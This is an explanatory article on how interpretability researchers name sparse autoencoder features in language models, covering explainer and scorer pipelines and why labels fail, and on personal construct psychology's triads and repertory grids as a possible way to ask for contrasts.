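# Contrastive construct elicitation as a method for naming learned features in neural networks

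## How does a learned feature get its name today?

Contrastive construct elicitation is an interview technique from personal construct psychology, which studies the distinctions people draw to make sense of the world. An interviewer shows someone three items, asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third, and writes down both ends of the distinction. The person then rates every item on that distinction, and the ratings fill one row of a table called a repertory grid.

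Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, can pick out millions of internal features, each of which responds to something in the network's input. They usually name a feature by showing a language model the inputs that activate it most and asking what those inputs have in common.

### Neurons, features and activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes long lists of numbers. A neuron is a unit that produces one of those numbers, called its activation at that token. A neuron with high activations on "Monday" and "Thursday" and near-zero activations everywhere else would be easy to name.

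Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that most real neurons are active in largely unrelated contexts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more properties of text than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions, each spread over many neurons. A "feature" is any direction or unit that responds to some property of the input. A single neuron can count as a feature, but the features that are easier to name tend to be directions.

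A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find those directions. Its input is the model's internal state at one token, a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, and its task is to output a copy of $h$. On the way it must pass through a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

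Entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. When $z_i$ is positive, the decoder adds $z_i$ times the feature's decoder direction, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the copy. A common training loss is $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalizes differences between the state and its copy, and the second penalizes activation, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each state from a small number of features (fewer than 60 at a time in the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues used).

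Training produces many features, identified only by index numbers. The autoencoder in *DECODE* (2026) turns the 3,584 numbers at one layer of Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight model from Google, into 16,384 features. Wider autoencoders for the same model have about 131,000 features at each of 42 layers, or about 5.5 million in total. At one minute per feature, a person would need more than forty years of full-time work to name them all.

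### The standard pipeline

The automatic method dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and test a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). Just over 1,000 neurons got a label that scored 0.8 or better. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly and that human labels were better. Sparse autoencoders then gave researchers more promising features to label. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an open-source pipeline for labelling these features. The group estimated that labelling 1.5 million of them would cost about $1,300 with an open model, against roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues describe the mature version of this pipeline, and most later work follows it with small changes.

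They first run the model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text and record where and how strongly each feature is active. In the 131,000-feature autoencoders, an average of 15% of the features at each layer were never active in that text.

Next they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. If they use only the passages with the highest activations, the label an explainer writes from them is a top-activation summary. Sampling from the whole range of activations gave better scores on average, but the labels were sometimes vague. Mixtures are common now. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, combines up to ten top passages with five from each quarter of the activation range.

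The active tokens in each passage are then marked. In one sample passage from the prompt, double angle brackets surround "over the moon" in the phrase "he was over the moon to find", and a note below gives the activations as 5, 6 and 9.

The marked passages go to the explainer, the model that writes the label (here, Llama 3.1 70B). Its instructions are to find the pattern in the marked text and describe it concisely, without listing several possible answers. The prompt includes "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment" as the example answer for the "over the moon" passage and two similar ones. The explainer here receives only passages on which the feature is active. Some recent variants add other passages, such as the pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which includes documents on which the feature is inactive.

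The last step tests the label. A second model, the scorer, uses it to predict how the feature behaves on passages that the explainer has not seen.

### How a scorer grades a label

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring, in which a scorer reads the label and a passage and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This method is slow, and Paulo and colleagues estimate that grading one feature on 100 passages takes about 497,000 input tokens if the scorer works token by token, compared with 17,000 for detection scoring. Researchers have also tended to run simulation only on passages where the feature is active, so a label that is far too broad can still score well.

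Detection is a less demanding task that tests whether a label picks out the right contexts. The scorer reads the label and a few unmarked passages, then says whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. Fuzzing uses marked passages to test whether the label picks out the right words. Some passages have marks on the tokens where the feature is active, others have them on the wrong tokens, and the scorer must say which passages are marked correctly.

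Both scores treat a label as a classifier that sorts passages into two piles. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that an explainer labels it "orders that contain the word 'stop'", and that a detection test uses 50 passages on which the feature is active and 20 on which it is silent, the numbers in EleutherAI's own design. The label fits the 32 active passages that say "don't stop" and misses the 18 that say "won't stop". It also wrongly catches four silent passages along the lines of "stop the car". (The label and the results are invented.)

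| Scorer's answer | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| "Active" | 32 | 4 |
| "Silent" | 18 | 16 |

Precision, the share of "active" answers that are right, is 32 / 36 = 0.89. Recall, the share of active passages that the scorer finds, is 32 / 50 = 0.64. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of silent passages that the scorer gets right, or (0.64 + 16/20) / 2 = 0.72. The two are averaged because the groups differ in size. A scorer that answered "active" every time would be right on 50 of 70 passages, or 71%, which is more than the 69% achieved with this label, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

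The score depends a good deal on the choice of silent passages. If they were random passages from the corpus, hardly any would contain "stop", the four false alarms would probably vanish, and balanced accuracy would rise to 0.82 even though the label was the same. EleutherAI acknowledged this problem and called random counterexamples a weak signal for precision.

In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, a typical label scored about 0.75 on both fuzzing and detection, while a random label from another feature scored 0.51. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted their passages. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). But the scores for a single label can differ sharply. "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" got 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could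 easily recognise a marked link but could not tell which part of a link would activate the feature.

A newer concern about fuzzing is that a good score may partly reflect how the test places its marks. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on 50 features, lower than two fixed rules that use the marks and ignore the label. Detection has no marks, and one scorer's result on it fell from 0.80 with the correct labels to 0.50 with shuffled ones, as it should in a test of labels.

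### Labels from vectors, weights and outputs

Several groups have since looked for ways to label features without summarizing their top examples, partly because such summaries are often too broad or miss what a feature does.

One option is to ask the model about the feature directly. A feature's decoder direction is in the same space as the model's internal states, so a researcher can add it to those states while the model processes a fixed question, and the model's answer describes the feature. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models to do this from the decoder direction alone, without passages or activations. Their best version, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, was trained on 48,000 pairs of features and labels. On features outside the training set, its labels agreed with the reference labels in 52%, 56% and 80% of cases, depending on the test set,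 compared with 1% to 3% for the same model without this training.

The effect is large, but the reference labels came from Neuronpedia, a public library of features whose labels are themselves summaries of top examples. Meng and colleagues also filtered out features whose examples showed no coherent pattern. Agreement therefore shows that a vector holds enough information to recover much of the standard label, but not whether the new label is better. In some hand-picked cases it looks better. Where Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states", the verbalizer produced "forever", the word on which the feature is consistently most active.

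*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts in the same way, then adds feedback based on the feature's activations. One model generates several labels for a vector, another writes texts to fit each label, and training favours the labels whose texts activate the feature strongly. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all. The label from SAEExplainer named the programming language Dart, and its text activated the feature strongly.

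In tests by He and colleagues at one layer of Gemma-2-9b, SAEExplainer scored 46% for generative accuracy, which measures whether texts written from a label activate the feature. Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, scored 21%. SAEExplainer was trained on something close to this measure, so its lead is expected, and it came out slightly behind on another measure at a second layer. Neuronpedia labels written by stronger explainers may be a more informative comparison. Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40%, and those by GPT-5 scored 39%. A better explainer closed most of the gap without a new method, so anyone testing a new way of asking will have to use the same explainer throughout.

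(A related method puts a model's whole internal state into words instead of a single feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe the state and another to rebuild it from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the objection that a sentence can identify a state perfectly well without telling anyone what the state does.)

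Researchers can also read a feature's weights directly, without a corpus or an explainer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a feature's encoder and decoder vectors with the model's vocabulary. The encoder side gives the input tokens that should switch the feature on, and the decoder side gives the output tokens that the feature makes more likely. For one feature of Gemma-2-9b, the list includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", which are easy to name without an explainer. Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its tokens form a tight enough cluster, and on the decoder side about a quarter of Gemma-2 features pass. They set the cut-offs at the median of one layer, so the exact share depends partly on that choice. The clusters seem real enough, since a language-model judge that was not shown these classifications mostly gave the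 same ones (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.83). In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a semantic feature also changed the prediction of its top token more than switching off a comparable non-semantic feature did.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, did something similar for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate one of the model's layers instead of copying its state. They took candidate tokens from the weights and kept those that activate the feature on their own. When a model used the resulting labels to write text that activates the feature, they worked as well as example-based labels or better. But only 25% to 59% of features, depending on the model, got such a label. Features that depend on context have no such tokens, and their example-based labels were also poor.

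The remaining approach describes what a feature does to the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the explainer a list of tokens instead of passages. One of its methods, VocabProj, projects the feature's vector onto the vocabulary to find these tokens. The other, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on a few random prompts and records which tokens' scores rise or fall most. The paper's leading example is a feature that is active on text about business competition and makes the model more likely to output the word "war". A good label needs both facts, which together suggest trade wars and bidding wars.

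Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the labels against both the inputs and the outputs of each feature. In the input test, a model used the label to write sentences that should and should not activate the feature. In the output test, a judge used the label to pick which of three sets of text the model had produced with the feature amplified. Labels from top examples generally scored higher on the input test and output-based labels scored higher on the output test, often by a wide margin. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence usually produced the best results on both tests, with gains of 6 to 10 points for Gemma-2. Output-based labels can also help activate features that no corpus example activates. Prompts built from them activated 62% of a sample of supposedly dead features in the residual stream, the running state that passes from layer to layer.

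These methods change the evidence or train a model to work without it, but most still rely on example-based labels at some stage. SAEVerbalizer and SAEExplainer both learn from such labels at the start, and output-based evidence works best alongside passages. The request to the explainer has changed much less since 2023. Paulo and colleagues varied the number of passages, their length and the use of step-by-step reasoning, and saw only small effects. The explainer still had to describe what a set of activating passages had in common. An interviewer with three items asks for a similarity and a difference in the same question, and records both. Would asking the explainer this way produce better feature labels?

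## Why do labels written from top activations go wrong?

Some labels go wrong because of the question or the examples, and asking for a difference as well as a similarity may help with these. It can't help when the fault comes from the feature itself.

A label is too broad if it fits inputs that don't activate the feature, and too narrow if it leaves out inputs that do. It may also name the wrong property, one that accompanies the real cause of the activation in the examples but not elsewhere.

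In one case from He and colleagues, GPT-5 gave a feature of Llama 3.1 8B the label "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". The feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a verb of that kind, so the label probably fitted every example GPT-5 saw. But the activation was zero on a sentence that a model wrote to fit the label, about an analyst who checks some figures and signs a report. A sentence with made-up titles such as "She Hates Paris" reached 12.4, about four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's records.

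GPT-5's label reads well, so the fault is hard to spot without new inputs. Such failures are common. He et al. tested Neuronpedia's default labels at two layers in each of three models, and texts that a model wrote from the labels activated the feature only 16% to 38% of the time. The label may be too broad or name the wrong property, or the feature may fail to activate on inputs that it should respond to.

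### Labels that are too broad

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate these causes by testing each label in several ways. For clarity, a model writes new texts from the label, and the score measures how far their activations stand above those of random texts from a corpus. For responsiveness, a model reads real passages from different parts of the activation range and judges which ones fit the label. The score measures how far the activations of the fitting passages stand above the rest. (Two further scores are purity, which is high if only fitting passages activate the feature strongly, and faithfulness, which is high if amplifying the feature makes the model write about the labelled concept.)

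One of their features responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". The label does well on responsiveness and purity because the real passages that activate the feature most strongly contain the word and most other passages don't. It does badly on clarity, presumably because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothes.

For 1,000 features sampled from one layer of Gemma-2-2b, Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.67 on responsiveness and 0.43 on clarity. In an autoencoder four times as large, responsiveness was about the same (0.64), but clarity fell to 0.29. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, so each concept is harder to describe exactly. They also wrote their own labels from top examples, using a better prompt and some changes to the data, and these scored higher on clarity, at 0.57 for the smaller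 autoencoder and 0.46 for the larger. So top examples are only part of the problem, and wording alone will probably change the scores in any comparison of two ways of asking.

Like the "stop" label, "belt" would probably pass a detection test with random silent passages, since few of them would contain the word.

EleutherAI tried a harder test in 2024. For each feature, the non-activating examples were passages that strongly activated the ten features with the most similar decoder directions. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance, and it rose again as the comparison features became less similar. The labels seemed to identify a general area of meaning but not a specific feature within it.

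EleutherAI added a caveat: similar features are often active on the same passages, and the group had not removed the passages where this happened. A scorer that correctly answered "active" for one of them would lose a point. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a scorer is right 80% of the time on both active and silent passages, and that a share $c$ of the supposedly silent passages are really active. Balanced accuracy is then

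$$\frac{0.8 + 0.8(1-c) + 0.2c}{2} = 0.8 - 0.3c$$

The score would be 0.65 if half of those passages were active, and it would reach 0.5 only if all of them were. Overlap between features could therefore explain a good part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

A newer experiment avoids this problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also takes passages from similar features, but keeps only those on which the tested feature is inactive. It reports AUROC, the probability that a scorer rates a random active passage above a random inactive one, where 0.5 is chance. For 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight models, average AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83 with random inactive passages, and between 0.64 and 0.71 with inactive passages from similar features. The labels lost much of their advantage over guessing but still beat chance. These autoencoders were fairly small,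 with four features for each dimension of the model's state, so even the features most similar to the tested one may not have been very similar. AUROC could fall more in a dictionary of 131,000 features.

### Labels that are too narrow

Top examples can also mislead in the other direction. Paulo and colleagues wrote labels for more than 500 features from three kinds of sample, then tested them on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 silent ones. These are the median scores:

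| Passages in the explainer's prompt | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Top activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The differences are small compared with the spread between features, and labels from top examples did slightly better on a third score, which measures how similar a label and a passage are in an embedding model. But these labels were better at rejecting passages that don't activate the feature and worse at recognising passages that activate it weakly. A test that used only top passages would have missed this weakness.

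For one feature, the label written from the top examples described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The label written from examples across the whole activation range also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television series, which suggests that the feature responds more to the letters "buff" than to the idea of a buffer. With the second label, the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

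For another feature, wider sampling made the label much worse. When the explainer was given only the top examples, it wrote a clear label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, it wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. The passages with weaker activations seem to have made the pattern harder to find.

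### Features that miss their own pattern

Even a perfect label will fail if the feature is active on only some of the inputs it appears to represent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure this without using a label. They collect 15 short passages that activate a feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly. GPT-4.1-mini reads them and writes ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. In early trials, they also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatic label, and the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general.

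The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that were common enough and still responded to shortened passages. Most of these had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

Those low values reflect gaps in the features rather than poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini. Human annotators compared passages with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

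One known cause is absorption. A feature for mathematics may not activate on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead, and the autoencoder's training favors using fewer features. Absorption may be one reason why average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

Even the lower of those averages is far above the 16% to 38% that He and colleagues found for texts written from default labels. The comparison is rough, because the two groups studied different autoencoders and Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features at the largest size. Still, among common features with simple triggers, problems seem to come from the label more often than from the feature.

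*DECODE* suggests that poor labels usually result from the features themselves rather than from how they are labelled. Three experts, helped by a classifier, sorted its 16,384 features and judged 45% to 51% of them well explained. Another 43% to 46% had examples with no coherent pattern, and only 5% to 9% had a visible pattern that the labels had missed. If these proportions are right, asking a better question could fix the labels of fewer than one feature in ten.

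There are reasons to doubt these categories. Each expert gave a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and the classifier that sorted the rest agreed poorly with a reference set. The experts read only passages on which the feature was active. Their only evidence from passages where it was inactive was in the automatic scores, which two of the three largely ignored, so they could easily have judged an overly broad label to be good.

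### What five cats in cartons can show

An invented example shows which evidence corrects each fault. Suppose the five images that most strongly activate a feature in an image model all show a cat in a carton. Three labels are possible: "cat", "carton" and "cat in a carton". Before seeing any images, an explainer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Features are not perfectly reliable, so assume this one activates on 90% of images that fit its true label and 10% of images that don't.

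All five images fit all three labels, so they have the same probability, $0.9^5$, under each label, and the odds between the labels do not change. More images that fit all three would not change the odds either.

The third row of the table adds a cat without a carton, which does not activate the feature. This result has probability 0.1 if the true label is "cat" and 0.9 under each of the other two labels. Multiplying by the earlier probabilities gives 0.05, 0.27 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives the values in the row. The last row adds an empty carton, which activates the feature.

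| Evidence so far | "Cat" | "Carton" | "Cat in a carton" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Five active images of cats in cartons | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Plus a silent cat without a carton | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Plus an active empty carton | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

The cat image that doesn't activate the feature nearly rules out "cat", but the odds between "carton" and "cat in a carton" are still three to two. Only the empty carton can separate those two labels. Inactive examples count against labels that cover them, so they correct labels that are too broad, while active examples count against labels that exclude them, so they correct labels that are too narrow. An explainer that sees only the top five images gets neither inactive examples for contrast nor a wider sample of active ones.

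The choice of silent example also matters. A silent picture of a mountain would not rule out any of the three labels, because it fits none of them. Most random silent examples also fit none of the labels, so adding them to an explainer's prompt may help little.

### Could active examples be enough?

The calculation leaves out something that an explainer might reasonably use. If "carton" were the right label, it would be odd for all five images to contain a cat. The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths call the general rule the size principle. If examples are random draws from all the inputs that fit the true label, and a label fits $N$ inputs, then the probability of any particular $n$ examples under that label is

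$$P(\text{examples} \mid \text{label}) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^n$$

as long as they all fit. Narrower labels have a smaller $N$, so they gain with every example.

The effect can be very strong. Suppose a collection has 1,000 images of cats, 500 of cartons and 50 of both, leaving aside the 10% of exceptions. If the feature responded to cartons, the chance that five random active images would all include a cat is about $(50/500)^5$, or one in 100,000. If it responded only to cats in cartons, all five would include a cat. Seeing five random active images that all show a cat in a carton would therefore raise the probability of "cat in a carton" from 0.2 to more than 0.999, without any images on which the feature is inactive.

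But top activations are the strongest cases, not random draws, and strength can depend on things that the feature doesn't require. Suppose that the feature responds to all cartons, and slightly more strongly if there is a cat inside. The top five images would then all show cats, even though nine cartons in ten have none. The cats are there because of how the images were selected, but an explainer that applied the size principle would treat them as strong evidence and confidently give a label that was too narrow. This may be what happened with the buffer feature.

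Random active passages come much closer to what the principle requires, and forty of them might be enough to narrow a broad label without any contrast. The explainer would need to know roughly how common each property is in the corpus, and to handle weak activations that fit no sensible label, as in the food example. But no number of active passages can separate two properties that always occur together in the corpus. Someone has to write a passage that has one property without the other and check whether the feature activates.

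## What are triads and repertory grids, and how are they used?

An explainer given only passages that activate a feature has no examples of what its label should exclude. The American clinical psychologist George Kelly noticed a similar gap in how people describe one another, and in 1955 he published an interview method in which the interviewer asks directly what each description contrasts with.

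Kelly started from the idea that people are always trying to anticipate events. Like scientists, they form expectations, test them and revise the ones that fail. Winter (2026) explains in *Personal Construct Psychology* that these expectations rest on personal constructs, which are two-ended distinctions such as "exciting–dull".

A construct includes both a likeness and a contrast, and Kelly thought the contrast was part of its meaning. Jack Adams-Webber, who trained under him, recalls in Mildred Shaw's collection *Recent Advances in Personal Construct Technology* (1981) that Kelly taught therapists to listen for contrasts their clients left unspoken. If a client said that all people are basically good, "good" would mean something slightly different depending on whether the contrast was a time when the client believed the opposite, a fear of doing something evil, or a pair of cynical parents.

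Kelly called the things people compare "elements". They can be people, objects, activities or passages of text. Two elements can be alike or different, but it takes at least three to show both a likeness and a contrast. His standard interview therefore uses triads, or sets of three, as Yorke (1983) explains in *The Repertory Grid*, a doctoral thesis critical of much of the method. The likeness a person names first is the construct's emergent pole, and the contrast is its implicit pole.

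### From a triad to a grid

An interview begins with the choice of elements. Kelly's clients usually described people they knew, and he gave them a list of roles to fill. A market researcher might use cars or cleaning products instead, as *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* suggests.

Mark Easterby-Smith, who used grids in management training, advises in Shaw's collection that the elements should all be of one kind and should cover the topic fairly. "Honest–dishonest" applies to most people but not to "attending meetings", so it wouldn't fit every element in a list that mixed colleagues with activities. A construct's range of convenience is the set of elements it applies to. He also recommends short lists. Six or seven elements are about the minimum for a computer analysis, and twelve are usually enough, although clinical psychologists often use 15 to 25.

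The question about each triad rarely has one right answer. Shaw gives the example of reading, writing and thinking, which three people pair in three different ways. One person says that reading and writing are organised activities, whereas thinking is haphazard. Another says that writing and thinking concern only oneself, whereas reading involves someone else's ideas. A third says that reading and thinking are fun, whereas writing is hard work.

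Some answers need a follow-up question. If someone answers that two managers both live in Brighton, we learn little about them as managers, so Easterby-Smith would ask how living there affects them. He would also probe vague constructs such as "OK–not so good", and he warns against constructs that fit nearly everyone or hardly anyone (for example, "copes well with weightlessness"). It is difficult to ask follow-up questions without suggesting the answers.

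Once both poles are written down, the person rates every element on the construct, including those that were not in the triad. Most interviewers use a five- or seven-point scale. Ticks and crosses are easier to analyse by hand but hide finer differences. Ranking the elements shows those differences but may force people to separate elements that seem equal to them, and people tend to think about the emergent pole and neglect the other. If a construct doesn't apply to an element, the person can mark that cell. Many such marks suggest a fault in the grid's design.

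The interviewer then presents another triad, and each new construct adds a row to the table. A grid with ten elements and ten constructs may take two hours. Yorke's respondents usually produced between ten and twenty constructs before they ran out. But they often hinted at others in conversation afterwards, and Yorke began to suspect that the procedure captured only the broadest constructs.

Grids soon dominated research on personal constructs. Winter reports that 96% of the field's published empirical studies used them according to a 1985 analysis, and 92% according to a 1990 analysis, although researchers have since turned to a wider range of methods. The George Kelly Society's *Repertory Grid Methods* puts the number of grid studies at about 3,000, on topics as varied as consumer preferences and children's understanding of physics.

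### Other ways to ask

Kelly called the use of separate triads the minimum-context form. In his full-context form, the person sees all the elements at once, usually as names on cards, and sorts them into piles. The person can move cards between piles as their reasons change, and the interviewer records the moves and the reasons. Yorke suspects that this form produces rather bland constructs, because each one has to apply to every element. Triads can produce more specific constructs, but some of the other elements may fall outside those constructs' range of convenience.

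In the sequential form, only one element of the triad changes each time. Kelly considered this a more demanding test of a person's constructs. Easterby-Smith advises against repeating two elements from one triad to the next, because people who have just compared them may struggle to find anything new to say.

Some interviewers prefer pairs to triads. In a worked example from *A Manual for the Repertory Grid*, the interviewer asks a client named Daniel whether he and his mother are more similar or more different. He says they are similar because both are anxious, and he gives "relaxed" as the opposite. When the interviewer asks how his parents differ, he says his father tends to be irresponsible and his mother is more committed, which supplies both poles of a construct at once. After nine pairs, he has run out of new constructs.

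Pairs are useful when the elements are complicated or hard to remember. Yorke cites an experiment by Frost and Braine in which people found it very difficult to compare three tastes, partly because they forgot them and partly because their sense of taste tired. But when two elements are alike, neither shows the contrast. Daniel had to draw "relaxed" from memory, and the interviewer could not tell whom he had in mind.

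Daniel's interviewer used the opposite method, which asks for the opposite of the quality that the similar pair shares. The difference method asks how the third element differs from that pair. Suppose someone describes two colleagues as ambitious. If asked for the opposite, they may simply say "not ambitious", which adds nothing. But if asked how a third colleague differs, they may say "does not trample on colleagues", which explains a good deal about what they meant by "ambitious". Easterby-Smith prefers the difference method for this reason, and experiments confirm that the choice of question affects the constructs people give.

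The difference method can also produce two poles that don't belong on the same scale. If two songs are sad and the third is fast, a listener might answer "sad–fast", but a fast, sad song has no clear place on that scale.

Laddering starts from a construct the person has already given. According to The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering*, it comes from the 1965 doctoral thesis of Dennis Hinkle, who believed that a construct's meaning lies in what it implies and what implies it. The interviewer asks which pole the person prefers and why, then why that reason matters, and so on. In Easterby-Smith's example, someone would rather be extrovert than introvert because people respect extroverts, and respect matters because it indicates that a person is valuable. Each "why" leads to a more general construct. Asking "what" or "how" leads to more specific ones. The same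 person might explain that an extrovert is keen to talk to strangers and an introvert avoids it.

Hinkle treated each "why" as a step up a hierarchy, with more important constructs at the top. Yorke thinks this goes too far. In one study of living rooms, a librarian mentioned "books in the living room" late in a downward ladder, among the most specific constructs, yet ranked it second in importance out of twenty. Hinkle also asked only about the preferred pole, and people's reasons for avoiding the other pole may not be the opposite of their reasons for choosing the preferred one.

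### How to choose the triads

The constructs a person gives depend on which elements appear together. Kelly chose many of his triads for a purpose. In his "Threat sort", the client compares a brother, a former friend and a threatening person, so the answer is likely to involve threat. This is useful if the interviewer wants to explore a particular subject, but it means the interviewer partly shapes the answers. Very dissimilar elements tend to bring out very general constructs, which Yorke points out may simply be vague.

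Random triads avoid the interviewer's preferences, but in a short interview some elements may come up several times and others hardly at all. A balanced incomplete block design solves this problem. It is a list of triads in which every element appears equally often and every pair of elements appears together equally often. Suppose there are $v$ elements and $b$ triads, each element appears in $r$ triads, and each pair appears together $\lambda$ times. Then

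$$3b = vr, \qquad 2r = \lambda(v-1)$$

The first equation counts the places in all the triads, three at a time. The second holds because each triad that contains a given element pairs it with two others. With six elements, $\lambda = 1$ would make $r$ equal to 2.5, which is impossible, so the smallest design has $\lambda = 2$, $r = 5$ and $b = 10$. If the elements are A to F, these ten triads will do:

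ABC, ABD, ACE, ADF, AEF, BCF, BDE, BEF, CDE, CDF

Six elements give 20 possible triads, and the smallest design in which every pair appears together equally often uses 10 of them. With 15 elements, the number in Yorke's grids for science teachers, the smallest such design uses 35 of the 455 possible triads. Yorke found that full designs would take too long, so he used half-designs, in which every element appeared equally often but some pairs appeared together more often than others.

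### A small worked grid

Suppose that someone compares six kinds of text: a message to a friend (A), a love letter (B), a recipe (C), a news report (D), a contract (E) and a safety notice (F). The interviewer uses three triads from the list above. (The grid is invented.)

For ADF, the person says the news report and safety notice are impersonal and the message is personal. For BDE, the news report and contract are formal and the love letter is casual. For CDF, the recipe and safety notice give instructions and the news report gives news. The person then rates all six texts on each construct, from 1 at the emergent pole to 5 at the implicit pole.

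| Emergent pole (1) | A | B | C | D | E | F | Implicit pole (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Personal |
| Formal | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Casual |
| Gives instructions | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Gives news |

The first two rows look similar, and a correlation measures how similar they are. Each row has a mean of 3, so the calculation uses each rating's distance from 3. If $x$ is a rating in the first row and $y$ is the rating below it, then

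$$r = \frac{\sum (x-3)(y-3)}{\sqrt{\sum (x-3)^2 \, \sum (y-3)^2}} = \frac{4+2+0+1+4+0}{\sqrt{14 \times 10}} = 0.93$$

The largest possible correlation is 1. The third construct has a correlation of 0.50 with the first and 0.37 with the second. The sign depends on which pole comes first. If the interviewer had written "casual" on the left and reversed the ratings, the correlation of 0.93 would be −0.93, but the grid would contain the same information.

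A grid with twenty constructs has 190 correlations, too many to take in. Principal components analysis condenses them. The constructs are usually put on a common scale first. The analysis then finds the weighted sum of constructs on which the elements vary most, then a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the small grid, the first component accounts for 75% of the variation and consists mostly of the two similar constructs. The second accounts for another 23% and mostly separates texts that give instructions from texts that give news. A map with these two components as its axes would show nearly all the differences between the six texts.

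Cluster analysis is the main alternative. Shaw's program FOCUS reorders the grid to put similar rows together and similar columns together, so the original ratings stay visible. Neither technique adds anything to what the person said. Kelly wrote that the computer contributes to "economy of the language employed, not to conceptualisation".

### What a high correlation shows

This person rated the six texts in nearly the same way on both constructs (a correlation of 0.93), but "formal" and "impersonal" may still mean different things to them. If the interviewer adds marriage vows, which are formal (1) and personal (5), the correlation falls to 0.49, even though the person's idea of formality has not changed. None of the first six texts was both formal and personal, so they could not separate the two constructs, just as five pictures of cats in cartons could not show whether a feature responded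 to the cat or the carton.

Easterby-Smith describes a manager who rated five people, including herself, her husband and her boss. She rated everyone she considered intellectual as "accepting" and everyone else as "critical". He suggests asking her whether she can think of someone who is intellectual but critical. If she can, that person becomes a new element. If she can't, the link between the two constructs is more likely to be a settled part of how she sees people, although five or six elements are little evidence.

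Yorke raises a related problem with principal components. When many constructs correlate highly, the first component becomes very large. This could mean that the person sees the subject in only one way, but it could also result from the choice of elements or the wording of the questions. The interviewer cannot distinguish these explanations by analyzing the ratings further and has to go back and ask the person.

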